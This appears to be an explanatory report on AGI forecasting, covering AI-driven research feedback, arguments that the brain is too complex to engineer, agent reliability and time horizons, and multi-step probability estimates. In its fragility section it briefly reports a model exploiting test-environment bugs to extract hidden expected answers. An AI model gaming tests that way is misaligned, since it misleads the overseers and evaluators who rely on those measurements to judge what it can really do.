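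Tests of AI systems as researchers give mixed results. According to system cards, the reports that laboratories publish with new models, the systems generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem but solved few complex debugging problems. Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its own researchers. In April 2026, Mythos Preview's decisions were better than the researchers' 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025. Outside the laboratories, a study with more than a hundred language researchers found that AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones. But when Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra had AI systems attempt four research projects autonomously, they found weaknesses in the systems' judgement and execution.

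Laboratories are paying for AI help. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026), on his software blog, describes an OpenAI chart in which spending on coding agents for the median researcher rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. Over 250 working days, that would be $150,000. These figures are good evidence that OpenAI expects a large benefit, but they measure the resources going into research, not the results.

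### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to quantify the whole loop. They measured capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, on which each 1 percent increase in effective compute adds about 0.065 points. With λ/β at 1, a 15 percent increase in research effort eventually makes algorithms about 15 percent more efficient, which adds roughly one point. So if each extra point of capability raises research effort by at least 15 percent, the added effort is enough to produce the next point, and progress can accelerate without more people or chips.

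They then looked for the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Claude Code in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was roughly zero. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain per point is

ln(4) / 16 ≈ 9 percent.

That is below 15 percent, so they conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, although it appears to be getting stronger.

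This conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9 and 15 percent suggests. If λ/β is 2.1, as it would be with Ho's tenfold rate of algorithmic progress, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and the 9 percent from a fourfold productivity gain exceeds it. A twofold gain, the top of METR's survey range, comes to only 4 percent per point, which is below both thresholds. The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year. If productivity doubled over the first twelve points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be 17 percent per point, which is above both thresholds.

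A second method in the same paper gives some support to the cautious answer. If laboratories divide their budgets sensibly, the extra research effort from one point of capability should equal the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor of about 0.15 to 0.3. A laboratory would therefore have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the 15 percent threshold. No laboratory publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low. The factor comes from work published in 2023, before coding agents existed, so it may be out of date.

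Two of the paper's researchers, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The pace of progress may not settle the question either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the feedback like an epidemic, with a reproduction number that compares the strength of the feedback with the rising difficulty of research. When this number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations, but the effect can be too small to notice at first. Progress can also be fast while the number is below 1, because the research was productive to begin with.

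Until the feedback sustains itself, AI's help brings AGI forward by a limited amount. A fourfold increase in research effort that then stays fixed gives a laboratory the effort it would otherwise have had later, when its people and chips had quadrupled. If those inputs triple each year, that is a lead of

ln(4) / ln(3) ≈ 1.3 years,

whatever the value of λ/β. If they grow only 1.5-fold a year, the same help is worth 3.4 years.

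## Is the brain too complex a system for engineers to match?

Forecasts based on computing power and research effort assume that enough of both will eventually produce AGI. Some critics argue that more chips and researchers won't be enough, because the brain belongs to a class of systems that engineers have never managed to design and may never be able to.

### Complicated machines and complex systems

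An airliner is complicated. It has millions of parts, but each has a fixed job, and engineers can calculate how far the wing will bend before anyone builds it. An economy is a complex adaptive system, which means it has many interacting parts whose behaviour changes with experience. If a government taxes diesel, hauliers change their routes, manufacturers redesign their engines, and voters may elect a different government. A model fitted to their behaviour before the tax can then fail. Brains are complex in the same way, because their connections change with use. The distinction doesn't depend on the number of parts, so a colony of a few hundred ants is a complex adaptive system, while a processor with billions of transistors is only complicated.

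The argument from rarity starts with the systems that cope with a wide range of situations nobody planned for, namely cells, brains, ecosystems and economies. Nobody designed these systems from a plan. They all grew through natural selection or the interaction of parts with narrower aims. A designer has to foresee what a machine will encounter, and the most impressive machines, such as airliners, work well because people keep their surroundings within known limits.

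The cell is the closest biologists have come to designing such a system. In *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome*, Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues (2016) tried to find the smallest genome a bacterium could live on. Their first design, based on what biologists knew about each gene, didn't produce a living cell. They succeeded only after disrupting genes at random in a copy of a natural genome to find which ones the cell could spare. Nobody knew what 149 of the 473 genes in the final version did.

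The paediatrician John Gall turned this kind of experience into a rule in *Systemantics* (1975), a humorous book about why systems fail. Gall claimed that every complex system that works evolved from a simple system that worked, and that a complex system designed from scratch never works and can't be made to work by patching it. He supported the rule with anecdotes rather than data.

The lack of successes in designing complex systems from scratch is weak evidence that it can't be done, because few people have tried. Hardly anyone has attempted to design an ecosystem or a cell this way. Central planning of economies is perhaps the clearest attempt, and its poor results do support the argument. Gall's rule also allows for success by starting with something simple that works and letting it grow.

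### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, leave no such opening. Jobst Landgrebe runs a German AI company and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. They hold that AGI is mathematically impossible, and compare it to a perpetual motion machine. Their argument has four steps:

1. Human intelligence is a capability of the brain and central nervous system, which form a complex system.
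2. To build a machine with that intelligence, engineers would have to emulate this system in software, using a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can model a complex system mathematically well enough to do that.
4. So nobody can build AGI.

One argument that complex systems can't be modelled is that they are chaotic, meaning that small differences grow into large ones. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely extends the useful forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply the error by about a thousand. Another argument is that the parts of a complex system and the relations between them keep changing, so data about its past may be a poor guide to its future.

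Landgrebe and Smith think conversation has the same difficulty. Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence, but may still rule the world*, repeats their example of deciding how long to pause before replying. The right pause depends on whether the occasion is a memorial dinner or a cocktail party, on the other person's social standing, and on whether they have just looked at their phone. Landgrebe and Smith think no set of training data could cover every combination of such factors.

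### Does a builder need a model of the brain?

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that nobody can model a complex system now. They write that nobody can model the central nervous system "using any existing form of mathematics". Alan Turing gave a real impossibility proof for the halting problem. He showed that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, because such a program would lead to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith derive no contradiction from the existence of AGI.

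They reply that no one will ever develop the necessary mathematics. Smith, quoted in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), thinks doing so would take a greater revolution than the invention of calculus. The book also cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who saw no prospect of such an advance. But as Rapaport points out, hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus either, and the opinion of two great physicists doesn't prove that the advance is impossible.

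Rapaport's more important objection is to the premise about emulation. Most AI researchers want a system that does what intelligent people do, and don't mind if it works differently inside. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who said that we can fly even though we still don't understand feathers. The system also doesn't have to be perfect. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers aren't that reliable. A car that has fewer serious accidents than people do would be good enough.

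Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, distinguishes between replicating a particular complex system and building one that behaves like others of its kind. The second might be possible even if Landgrebe and Smith's claims about modelling were true. Nobody can predict weeks ahead exactly where a particular hurricane will come ashore, but meteorologists can simulate a storm that behaves as hurricanes typically do. Similarly, chaos might prevent anyone from building a copy of your brain that always makes the choices you would make, but AGI only requires a new system with abilities in the human range.

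Simon's *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024) compares this to a 1980s drum machine that couldn't reproduce the subtle timing of a human drummer, but that musicians still used to make music. Simon also questions how well people cope with complex systems. They can't predict next month's weather, so they pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion, and most investors fail to beat the stock market. People muddle through with rough rules rather than mastering these systems, and Landgrebe and Smith haven't shown that a computer can't do the same.

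Simon adds that some software may be complex in Landgrebe and Smith's sense. They list seven features of complex systems, and he finds counterparts for them in neural networks or in simulations such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose squares switch on and off according to simple rules.

| Feature | Meaning | Simon's counterpart in software |
|---|---|---|
| Change | The parts and their interactions change over time | Parameters change during training |
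| Element-dependent interactions | Different kinds of part play different roles | Different layers of a network do different jobs |
| Force overlay | All four basic forces of physics act together | Arguably present within a simulation |
| Non-ergodicity | Averaging over possible states doesn't predict the system's path | Training gets stuck at settings that no small change improves |
| Drivenness | An energy source keeps the system out of equilibrium | Arguably present within a simulation |
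| Context-dependence | The boundary with the environment keeps shifting | Networks take context into account as they run |
| Chaos | Small initial differences can become large | Small differences can send training towards different results |

Some of these matches are loose. For example, a network that reads context doesn't have a shifting boundary with its environment the way a cell does. But the comparison still counts against the view that a program on an ordinary computer must behave as predictably as the computer's circuits.

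The second edition, from 2025, keeps the original argument and extends it to large language models. In it, Landgrebe and Smith describe AI systems as pieces of mathematics that can't think, feel or will. They also say that AI researchers ignore practical intelligence, which is knowing how to do something as opposed to knowing facts about it.

They also deny ever requiring a perfect emulation. In their view, nobody can model how even a foraging parrot deals with a new situation, so nobody knows how to build that ability at any level of accuracy. They think language models can't have it, because these models respond only from patterns in their training text.

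This answer still assumes that engineers need a predictive model of an ability before they can build it. Landgrebe and Smith accept elsewhere that no mathematical model describes how friction on a tyre slows a vehicle, so engineers have to test tyres in other ways. They also liken the design of neural networks to alchemy, because developers try different data and designs until something works. If trial and error can produce a working system, developers don't need equations for intelligence. The limits of mathematics therefore don't settle whether trial and error can produce AGI, which is an empirical question.

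Whether a machine really thinks is also a separate question from how hard transformative AI is to build. A system that coped with the world's problems about as adequately as people do would meet Landgrebe and Smith's definition of AGI even if it understood nothing, and it could transform the economy.

### A proof that learning is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer a formal proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thought may be a form of computation, but argue that engineers still can't create human-like intelligence by machine learning in any practical amount of time.

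Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who can draw as many examples as she likes of situations paired with human-like behaviour. She has to use these to find a program, below a certain size, that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance. If 10 of 1,000 possible responses to a situation are human-like, chance is 1 percent, so the standard is very low. The researchers show that a fast method for this task could also solve a problem already known to be NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the AI systems of the near future can at best be "decoys".

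NP-hardness describes a problem's worst case, as a simpler NP-hard problem shows. The task is to decide whether any selection of whole numbers from a list adds up to exactly a given total. With six numbers, there are 64 selections to check. With 60 numbers, there are about 10¹⁸, which would take a computer 37 years at a billion selections per second. Cleverer methods are faster, but nobody has found one that is fast on every long list.

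In the list 1, 3, 5, 11, 22, 45, each number is larger than the sum of all those before it. To find numbers that add up to 61, you can therefore start with the largest and take every number that still fits. You take 45, leaving 16, skip 22, and then take 11 and 5. With 60 numbers of this kind, the method needs at most 60 steps. The general problem is just as hard as before, but the structure of these lists makes them easy.

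Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, found the corresponding gap in the proof, which relies on an unjustified assumption about how situations and behaviours are distributed. The proof shows that no fast method can learn from every possible collection of examples, including ones constructed to be hard. Human behaviour is one particular collection with a lot of structure. For instance, people act similarly in similar situations and reuse the same words and concepts. Repairing the proof would require showing that human behaviour is among the hard cases.

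Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to doing that. One is that nobody has defined "human-like" precisely enough for a theorem. The other is that every learning method has biases that make some patterns easier for it to find than others, so a proof would have to consider whether those biases suit human behaviour.

Practical experience also suggests that worst-case results are a poor guide here. Training even a small neural network to fit arbitrary data is NP-hard, but developers routinely train very large ones. A pessimist in 2010 could have used the same kind of result to rule out machine translation. Some parts of human intelligence may still be hard cases, but the theorem doesn't identify any.

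### Birds and aeroplanes

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, makes a fuller version of Fredkin's point about feathers. He argues that the brain's complexity, mystery and efficiency are almost no evidence that transformative AI is hard to build. Evolution tends to produce intricate and efficient designs even where a simple, wasteful one would serve human purposes as well or better. Birds are far more intricate than the first aeroplanes and, unlike them, can heal and reproduce, but the Wright brothers were still able to build a working aeroplane once engines had become powerful enough for their weight.

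By his reasoning, the brain's complexity shouldn't change the odds that AI is easy or hard to build if we would expect to find a complicated brain in either case. Suppose a simple neural network ten times the size of the brain would be enough for transformative AI. The brain would still look exactly as complicated as it does now, because evolution built it under its own constraints.

The same reasoning weakens the argument from rarity. Cells and brains arose before there were engineers, so they would have come from natural selection even if they were easy to design. We have evidence of how hard a system is to design only if people have tried to design it.

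But flight is a simpler goal than AGI. It is a single ability, and the pioneers could see at once whether a machine had left the ground. AGI has to match people at virtually every cognitive task, which is more like building a machine that can also perch, hunt and raise chicks. The comparison fits transformative AI better, since aeroplanes changed the world without doing most of what birds do. Kokotajlo expects network size and the amount of training to matter for AI as engine power did for flight. The large gains from scaling support him, though they don't show how much scale is enough.

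### Grown rather than designed

A more direct answer to the argument from rarity is that nobody designs most of what is in a neural network. Developers choose the network's layout, the training data and a measure of error, but training sets the billions of parameters. Researchers still can't explain most of what a trained model has learned. Developers also follow something like Gall's rule, since they usually test a method on small models before using it on large ones.

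So even if nobody can design a mind from a plan, developers may not have to. Today's models are good evidence that training can produce a wide range of behaviour. A single model can translate a contract, explain a pun and write working software, and nobody programmed these abilities separately. Landgrebe and Smith gave the failure to understand puns as an example of what goes wrong when a computer lacks an adequate model of language, but that example is now out of date.

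The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's older critique had a similar problem. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that machines without bodies or a culture could never have general intelligence. Fjelland thinks Landgrebe and Smith have shown that Dreyfus was basically right. But Fjelland also reports that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook, think Dreyfus's arguments applied mainly to programs built from logical rules that couldn't learn.

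The success of training doesn't fully answer the argument from rarity, for two reasons. Much of the variety in a language model's behaviour comes from text written by people, so training partly relies on what complex systems had already produced. Training might also work less well for abilities that people have never written down, such as the practical know-how that Landgrebe and Smith emphasise.

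Most models also stop learning when their training ends. After that they can use new information in the text or files in front of them, but their parameters stay fixed. A brain or an economy keeps reorganising itself for as long as it exists. A model can therefore be very capable without being fully adaptive, and a job that lasts for months may require both. (How reliably AI systems work over such periods is a further question.)

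### How interdependent parts slow improvement

Complexity could also slow the development of AGI without making it impossible. *Role of design complexity in technology improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) models a technology as a set of parts, each with a cost. Changing one part means changing the *d* − 1 others it interacts with. In the model, inventors pick a part at random, try random new versions of it and the parts connected to it, and keep the new versions only if their total cost is lower.

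As the technology improves, a random change is less and less likely to beat what is already there. In the simplest case, the chance of success is proportional to *C*^*d*, where *C* is the current cost, because all *d* new parts have to be good together. Each success lowers the cost by some fraction of *C*. After *t* attempts,

d*C*/d*t* ∝ −*C* × *C*^*d*, so *C* ∝ *t*^(−1/*d*).

To halve the cost, inventors therefore need 2^*d* times as many attempts as they have made so far. That is twice as many if every part is independent, eight times if parts come in groups of three, and about a thousand times if they come in groups of ten. When some parts have more connections than others, the hardest part to improve can hold back the whole technology, and long periods without progress may end in sudden large gains.

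This offers one explanation of why ideas become harder to find. If efficiency is 1/*C*, the model gives the same equation as the research production function, with β equal to *d* in the simplest case. More generally, β is γ*d*, where γ measures how quickly better versions of a single part become scarce. If attempts rise in proportion to research effort, then

λ/β = 1/(γ*d*).

Forethought's best guess for AI software was that λ/β lies between 1 and 4, which would put γ*d* between 0.25 and 1. On those figures, interdependence hasn't slowed AI software much so far. Part of the reason may be that training calculates which direction of change in each parameter would reduce the error, so it can adjust billions of interdependent parameters together rather than changing them at random. The model of random trials better fits the developers' choices, such as which data, network layout and training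 method to combine.

Those choices could become more tightly linked. Suppose AGI needs long-term memory, planning and perception, and a change to any of them means reworking the other two. With *d* at 3 and γ at 1, λ/β would be one third. If AI systems then took over the research and the stock of chips stayed fixed, each doubling of efficiency would take four times as long as the one before.

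## Are engineered systems too fragile to do long and varied work?

Much human work lasts for weeks or months and rarely goes as planned, so AGI has to be dependable as well as capable. Some critics doubt that engineers can achieve this, because engineered systems work under the conditions their designers planned for and tend to fail outside them. Small errors also accumulate over a long task. Suppose an AI system gets each step right 99 percent of the time and a single mistake ruins the whole task. It then completes 100 steps with a probability of

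0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

and 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts.

### Firebreaks in the wrong place

In the late 1990s, the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle proposed a general explanation of this fragility in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*. They argued that optimising a system can make it robust against expected shocks but fragile against others. The standard example is a forest managed to produce as much timber as possible. The manager clears many firebreaks where sparks are common and few elsewhere, where a break would mostly waste land. The forest then survives ordinary sparks very well, but a spark in an unusual place, or a gap in a firebreak, can burn an enormous area.

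Training also optimises a model for the situations in its training data, so we might expect the same pattern in AI. But the theory doesn't show that engineered systems are more fragile than brains, because Carlson and Doyle apply it to evolved systems too. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) gives the example of organisms that tolerate large changes in their environment but die when a microscopic pathogen damages the mechanism that regulates them. Designers can also make a system less fragile by giving up some performance. When *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* added risk aversion to the forest model, disastrous fires became much rarer, but the forest produced somewhat less timber.

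Robin Hanson argues instead that software grows rigid with age. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he describes how each change programmers make to adapt a large program to new needs makes the next one harder, until starting again takes less work. Neural networks can have a similar problem. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) found that networks trained on long series of tasks gradually lost the ability to learn new ones. Resetting a few little-used units at a time largely prevented this. AI companies mostly avoid the problem by replacing their models every few months, but that wouldn't help a system that has to learn one job over several years.

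### The half-life of an AI agent

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) turns the argument about accumulating errors into a testable model. It assumes that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. The agent's 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work would have a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work.

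The model also predicts how much shorter a task must be for the agent to succeed 80 percent of the time:

ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32.

The 80 percent horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in METR's original study, the two were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to a third, given the noise in the data.

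Later agents fit a constant failure rate less well. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. A constant failure rate would imply an 80 percent horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes, only 9 percent of the 50 percent horizon. On the newer set, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of a little over one hour, again a ratio of roughly a tenth.

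Part of this gap comes from how METR fits its curve. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and because METR's formula treats such failures as almost impossible, a few of them flatten the whole curve (METR 2026). When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50 percent horizon fell to 9 hours and its 80 percent horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. The ratio between the two horizons was then similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. But Opus 4.6 did fail some of those easy tasks, and an employer would care about such failures.

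The newest time-horizon estimates are too uncertain for a useful comparison. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set, it had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

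Hamilton (2026) tested the half-life model by letting the failure rate change during a task. In his version, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *h* is the 50 percent horizon. If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant. If *k* is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, and if it is above 1, the rate rises. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for people. We calculated what these values would mean for workers with the same 50 percent horizon.

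| Length of task | Constant failure rate (*k* = 1) | *k* = 0.6 | *k* = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth of the 50% horizon | 99% | 96% | 88% |
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to it | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A failure rate that falls as a task goes on implies fewer failures on very long tasks than a constant rate does, but more on short ones. Because of these results, Ord gave up the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

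But a curve like Hamilton's can also appear when the failure rate doesn't fall during any task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half. It completes 73 percent of one-hour tasks. If all tasks were equally hard and the failure rate were constant, it would complete only 0.6 percent of 16-hour tasks. Instead it completes 25 percent, nearly all of them from the easier half.

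Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, used repeated attempts at the same task to separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as to succeed once at a two-hour task that is equally difficult per hour. If the risk fell during a task, the two-hour attempt would be more likely to succeed, because its second hour would be less risky than the first hour of a new attempt. Zhao found no model in METR's data for which the risk clearly fell, and for the five leading models on the original tasks, it seemed to rise.

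This doesn't establish that agents get worse as they work. On the newer tasks, the apparent rise disappears when Zhao includes only tasks with measured human times. METR's data also never include the same task at two lengths, so a task's difficulty for an AI agent may grow faster than the time people need to do it. Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics.

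Experiments that vary the length of one kind of task avoid that confusion. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) describes 10,664 runs by nine models on generated tasks of different lengths. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a constant chance of failure per step fitted the results best. In the others, strong models were often almost perfect up to some length and then failed abruptly. So Ord's original model may describe some kinds of work well even if it doesn't fit METR's varied tasks.

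On METR's tasks, random slips aren't the main reason for failure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks close to its 50 percent horizon, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an independent 50 percent chance on every attempt, six attempts at a task would all have the same result only 3 percent of the time, so GPT-5 evidently lacked something that particular tasks required.

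### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

Engineers have long known how to deal with random errors. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), the mathematician John von Neumann showed that a machine can be much more reliable than its parts. Suppose three copies of a component each give a wrong answer 10 percent of the time, and the machine takes a majority vote. The vote is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong:

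3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

If a component makes errors 10 percent of the time, taking the majority vote of three independent copies lowers the error rate to 2.8 percent, and using five copies lowers it to 0.9 percent. The component that counts the votes can fail too, but von Neumann showed that copying it as well keeps the system reliable, as long as each part's error rate is low enough.

The calculation holds only if the copies fail independently. If half of each copy's errors have a cause that affects all three, the vote is wrong 5.8 percent of the time, and adding more copies can't bring that below 5 percent. Copies of one AI model share their training, so they share many of their mistakes. Voting wouldn't help GPT-5 with the tasks it always fails. Even if somebody could check every answer and keep any correct one, extra attempts would solve at most about two thirds of the tasks near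 its horizon. Using models from different companies should help more, though they learn from much of the same text.

Correcting errors often takes less computation than voting. If an agent makes a mistake in 1 percent of steps, finding and correcting nine tenths of those mistakes raises its chance of completing 100 steps from 37 to 90 percent.

Training large AI models already depends on this kind of repair. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of training on 16,384 chips, with 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Meta attributed more than three quarters of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. If every interruption had forced Meta to start again, each attempt would have had around a one in 10¹⁸² chance of lasting 54 days. But the system regularly saved its progress, so each failure lost only the work since the last save. The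 system spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training, and only three interruptions needed significant manual work.

That method works best when a failure is obvious. A broken chip usually stops the run, but an agent that misunderstands its instructions in the second hour may carry on for days. Automatic checks can also reward an agent that passes them without doing the work, so adding more checks is not enough unless they are also better. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited bugs in the test environment, for example by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. Its 50 percent horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours depending on how METR treated the cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR considers neither figure reliable.

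### Unfamiliar and untidy work

The best-known tests of whether AI can do unfamiliar tasks are the ARC-AGI series, which the computer scientist François Chollet began in 2019. In the first two versions, a model sees a few examples of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that changes one into another, then apply it to a new grid. When the second version appeared in 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored about 3 percent on it, compared with 53 percent on the first. In the third version, from March 2026, the player has to discover the rules and goals of interactive environments. People can solve all of them, but the best AI model initially scored 0.5 percent.

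By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 test, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model used the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. With a harness that included OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context, it scored 99.9 percent.

These results support the fragility argument in one respect, because scores collapsed at first on each new version. But the weakness didn't last, and much of what remained on the third version came from the harness, the software around the model. Depending so heavily on the harness is still a kind of fragility, since somebody has to build a suitable one for each job. Six months is also long enough for developers to prepare for a type of test, even if the particular environments remain secret.

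Ordinary work is unfamiliar to AI agents in other ways. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and when their work was judged as a whole instead of scored automatically. METR also acknowledges that few of its tasks penalize a single mistake, a point Witkin stresses in *Against the METR graph*. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord said he expected at least one blatant error in every hour of conversation with a leading model.

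Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with OpenAI's data on how its staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI completed with 80 percent success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. These data are better evidence about actual work than a benchmark, but they cover only four months at one company. Staff may also give better models harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement.

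### A barrier or a falling cost?

If fragility were a fixed barrier, the failure rate should have stopped falling at some point. Under Ord's original model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon in February 2025 meant a failure rate of about 1.2 percent per minute of human work, compared with about 0.1 percent for Opus 4.6 a year later. The 80 percent horizon grew more slowly, from 15 minutes to a little over an hour, although METR found that other reasonable fits to the data could double the later figure. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that progress was still fast in November 2026 but increasingly hard to measure.

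So the evidence favours a failure rate that falls as a task goes on, at least for software tasks with clear goals. Much less is known about very high reliability. If an agent has a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours, its 99 percent horizon would be about ten minutes with a constant failure rate, but only 37 seconds with a falling one (*k* = 0.6). METR doesn't report 99 percent horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

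If both horizons keep doubling every four months, the 99 percent horizon lags the 50 percent horizon by about two years with a constant failure rate, or about three and a half years if *k* is 0.6. AI systems could be useful for some work sooner. A laboratory can use a system that proposes ten drug candidates and is wrong about nine, if it can afford to test them all. But a system that runs a power grid has to be right almost every time, and a long record of success in normal weather would be weak evidence of how it would handle a storm that its designers hadn't planned for.

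## How many separate things have to go right?

An unreliable agent is likely to fail at a long task because each step is another chance to fail, and forecasters can apply the same arithmetic to AI development. If AGI requires many separate achievements, it may be unlikely even if each one is fairly likely. The best-known estimate of this kind, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders's *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), multiplies the probabilities of ten steps to get 0.4 percent.

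### Ten steps to a demanding milestone

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest about AI that could do almost every task of economic or strategic value for roughly what a person costs. They set the price at $25 an hour and called such a system "transformative AGI". It has to do physical work as well as desk work, so it is further off than AGI as Davidson defines it, and possibly than transformative AI. Sanders later said that they would have given higher odds for AI that was merely as intelligent as people, or that doubled the world's output.

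In the table, each chance assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded. We added the running product.

| Step, by 2043 | Chance | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find good enough algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI systems can learn jobs faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| An hour of human-level work costs under $25 to run | 16% | 3.8% |
| Manufacturers turn out cheap, capable robots in bulk | 60% | 2.3% |
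| Chip and electricity production expands enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't delay the result past 2043 | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause such a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression doesn't | 95% | 0.40% |

The whole calculation is

0.6 × 0.4 × 0.16 × 0.6 × 0.46 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004.

The probabilities of the first five steps multiply to 1.1 percent and those of the last five to 38 percent, so the low overall estimate comes mostly from the technology and manufacturing steps. With more time for each step, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of reaching the milestone by 2100 at 41 percent.

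### How sensitive is the product?

If ten independent steps each have a 90 percent chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent. At 80 percent each, it is 11 percent, and at 95 percent each, it is 60 percent. The last result is more than five times the second, yet few people could say whether a step that nobody has attempted deserves 80 or 95 percent.

The ten probabilities in the paper have a geometric mean of about 58 percent, which multiplied by itself ten times gives 0.4 percent. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were too pessimistic about every step, and each chance of failure should be half as large, the probability of success would rise from 60 to 80 percent for algorithms, for example, and from 16 to 58 percent for running costs. The product of all ten would rise to 12 percent, thirty times the published figure.

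### Where long chains go wrong

Multiplying conditional probabilities is a valid rule, so any error has to come from the numbers or from the choice of steps. One common mistake is to estimate each step separately when they tend to succeed together. Imagine that AI progress over the next two decades will be either fast or slow, with equal odds. If it is fast, each of five technical steps has a 90 percent chance, and if it is slow, each has a 20 percent chance. Every step considered alone then has a 55 percent chance, and multiplying five of those gives 5 percent. But the true chance that all five succeed is

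½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.30.

The chain gives the right answer if the forecaster raises the later probabilities after each success. Once the first step has succeeded, progress is probably fast, so the second step should get 77 percent, the third 87, and the last two about 90 each. Estimating these numbers well requires picturing a world in which several surprising things have already happened, and most people base their estimates too much on the present.

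Another mistake is to treat a step as necessary when there is a way around it. If cheap robots have a 60 percent chance of arriving, and AI has a 50 percent chance of managing without them by directing human workers through headsets, the probability for that step should be 80 percent.

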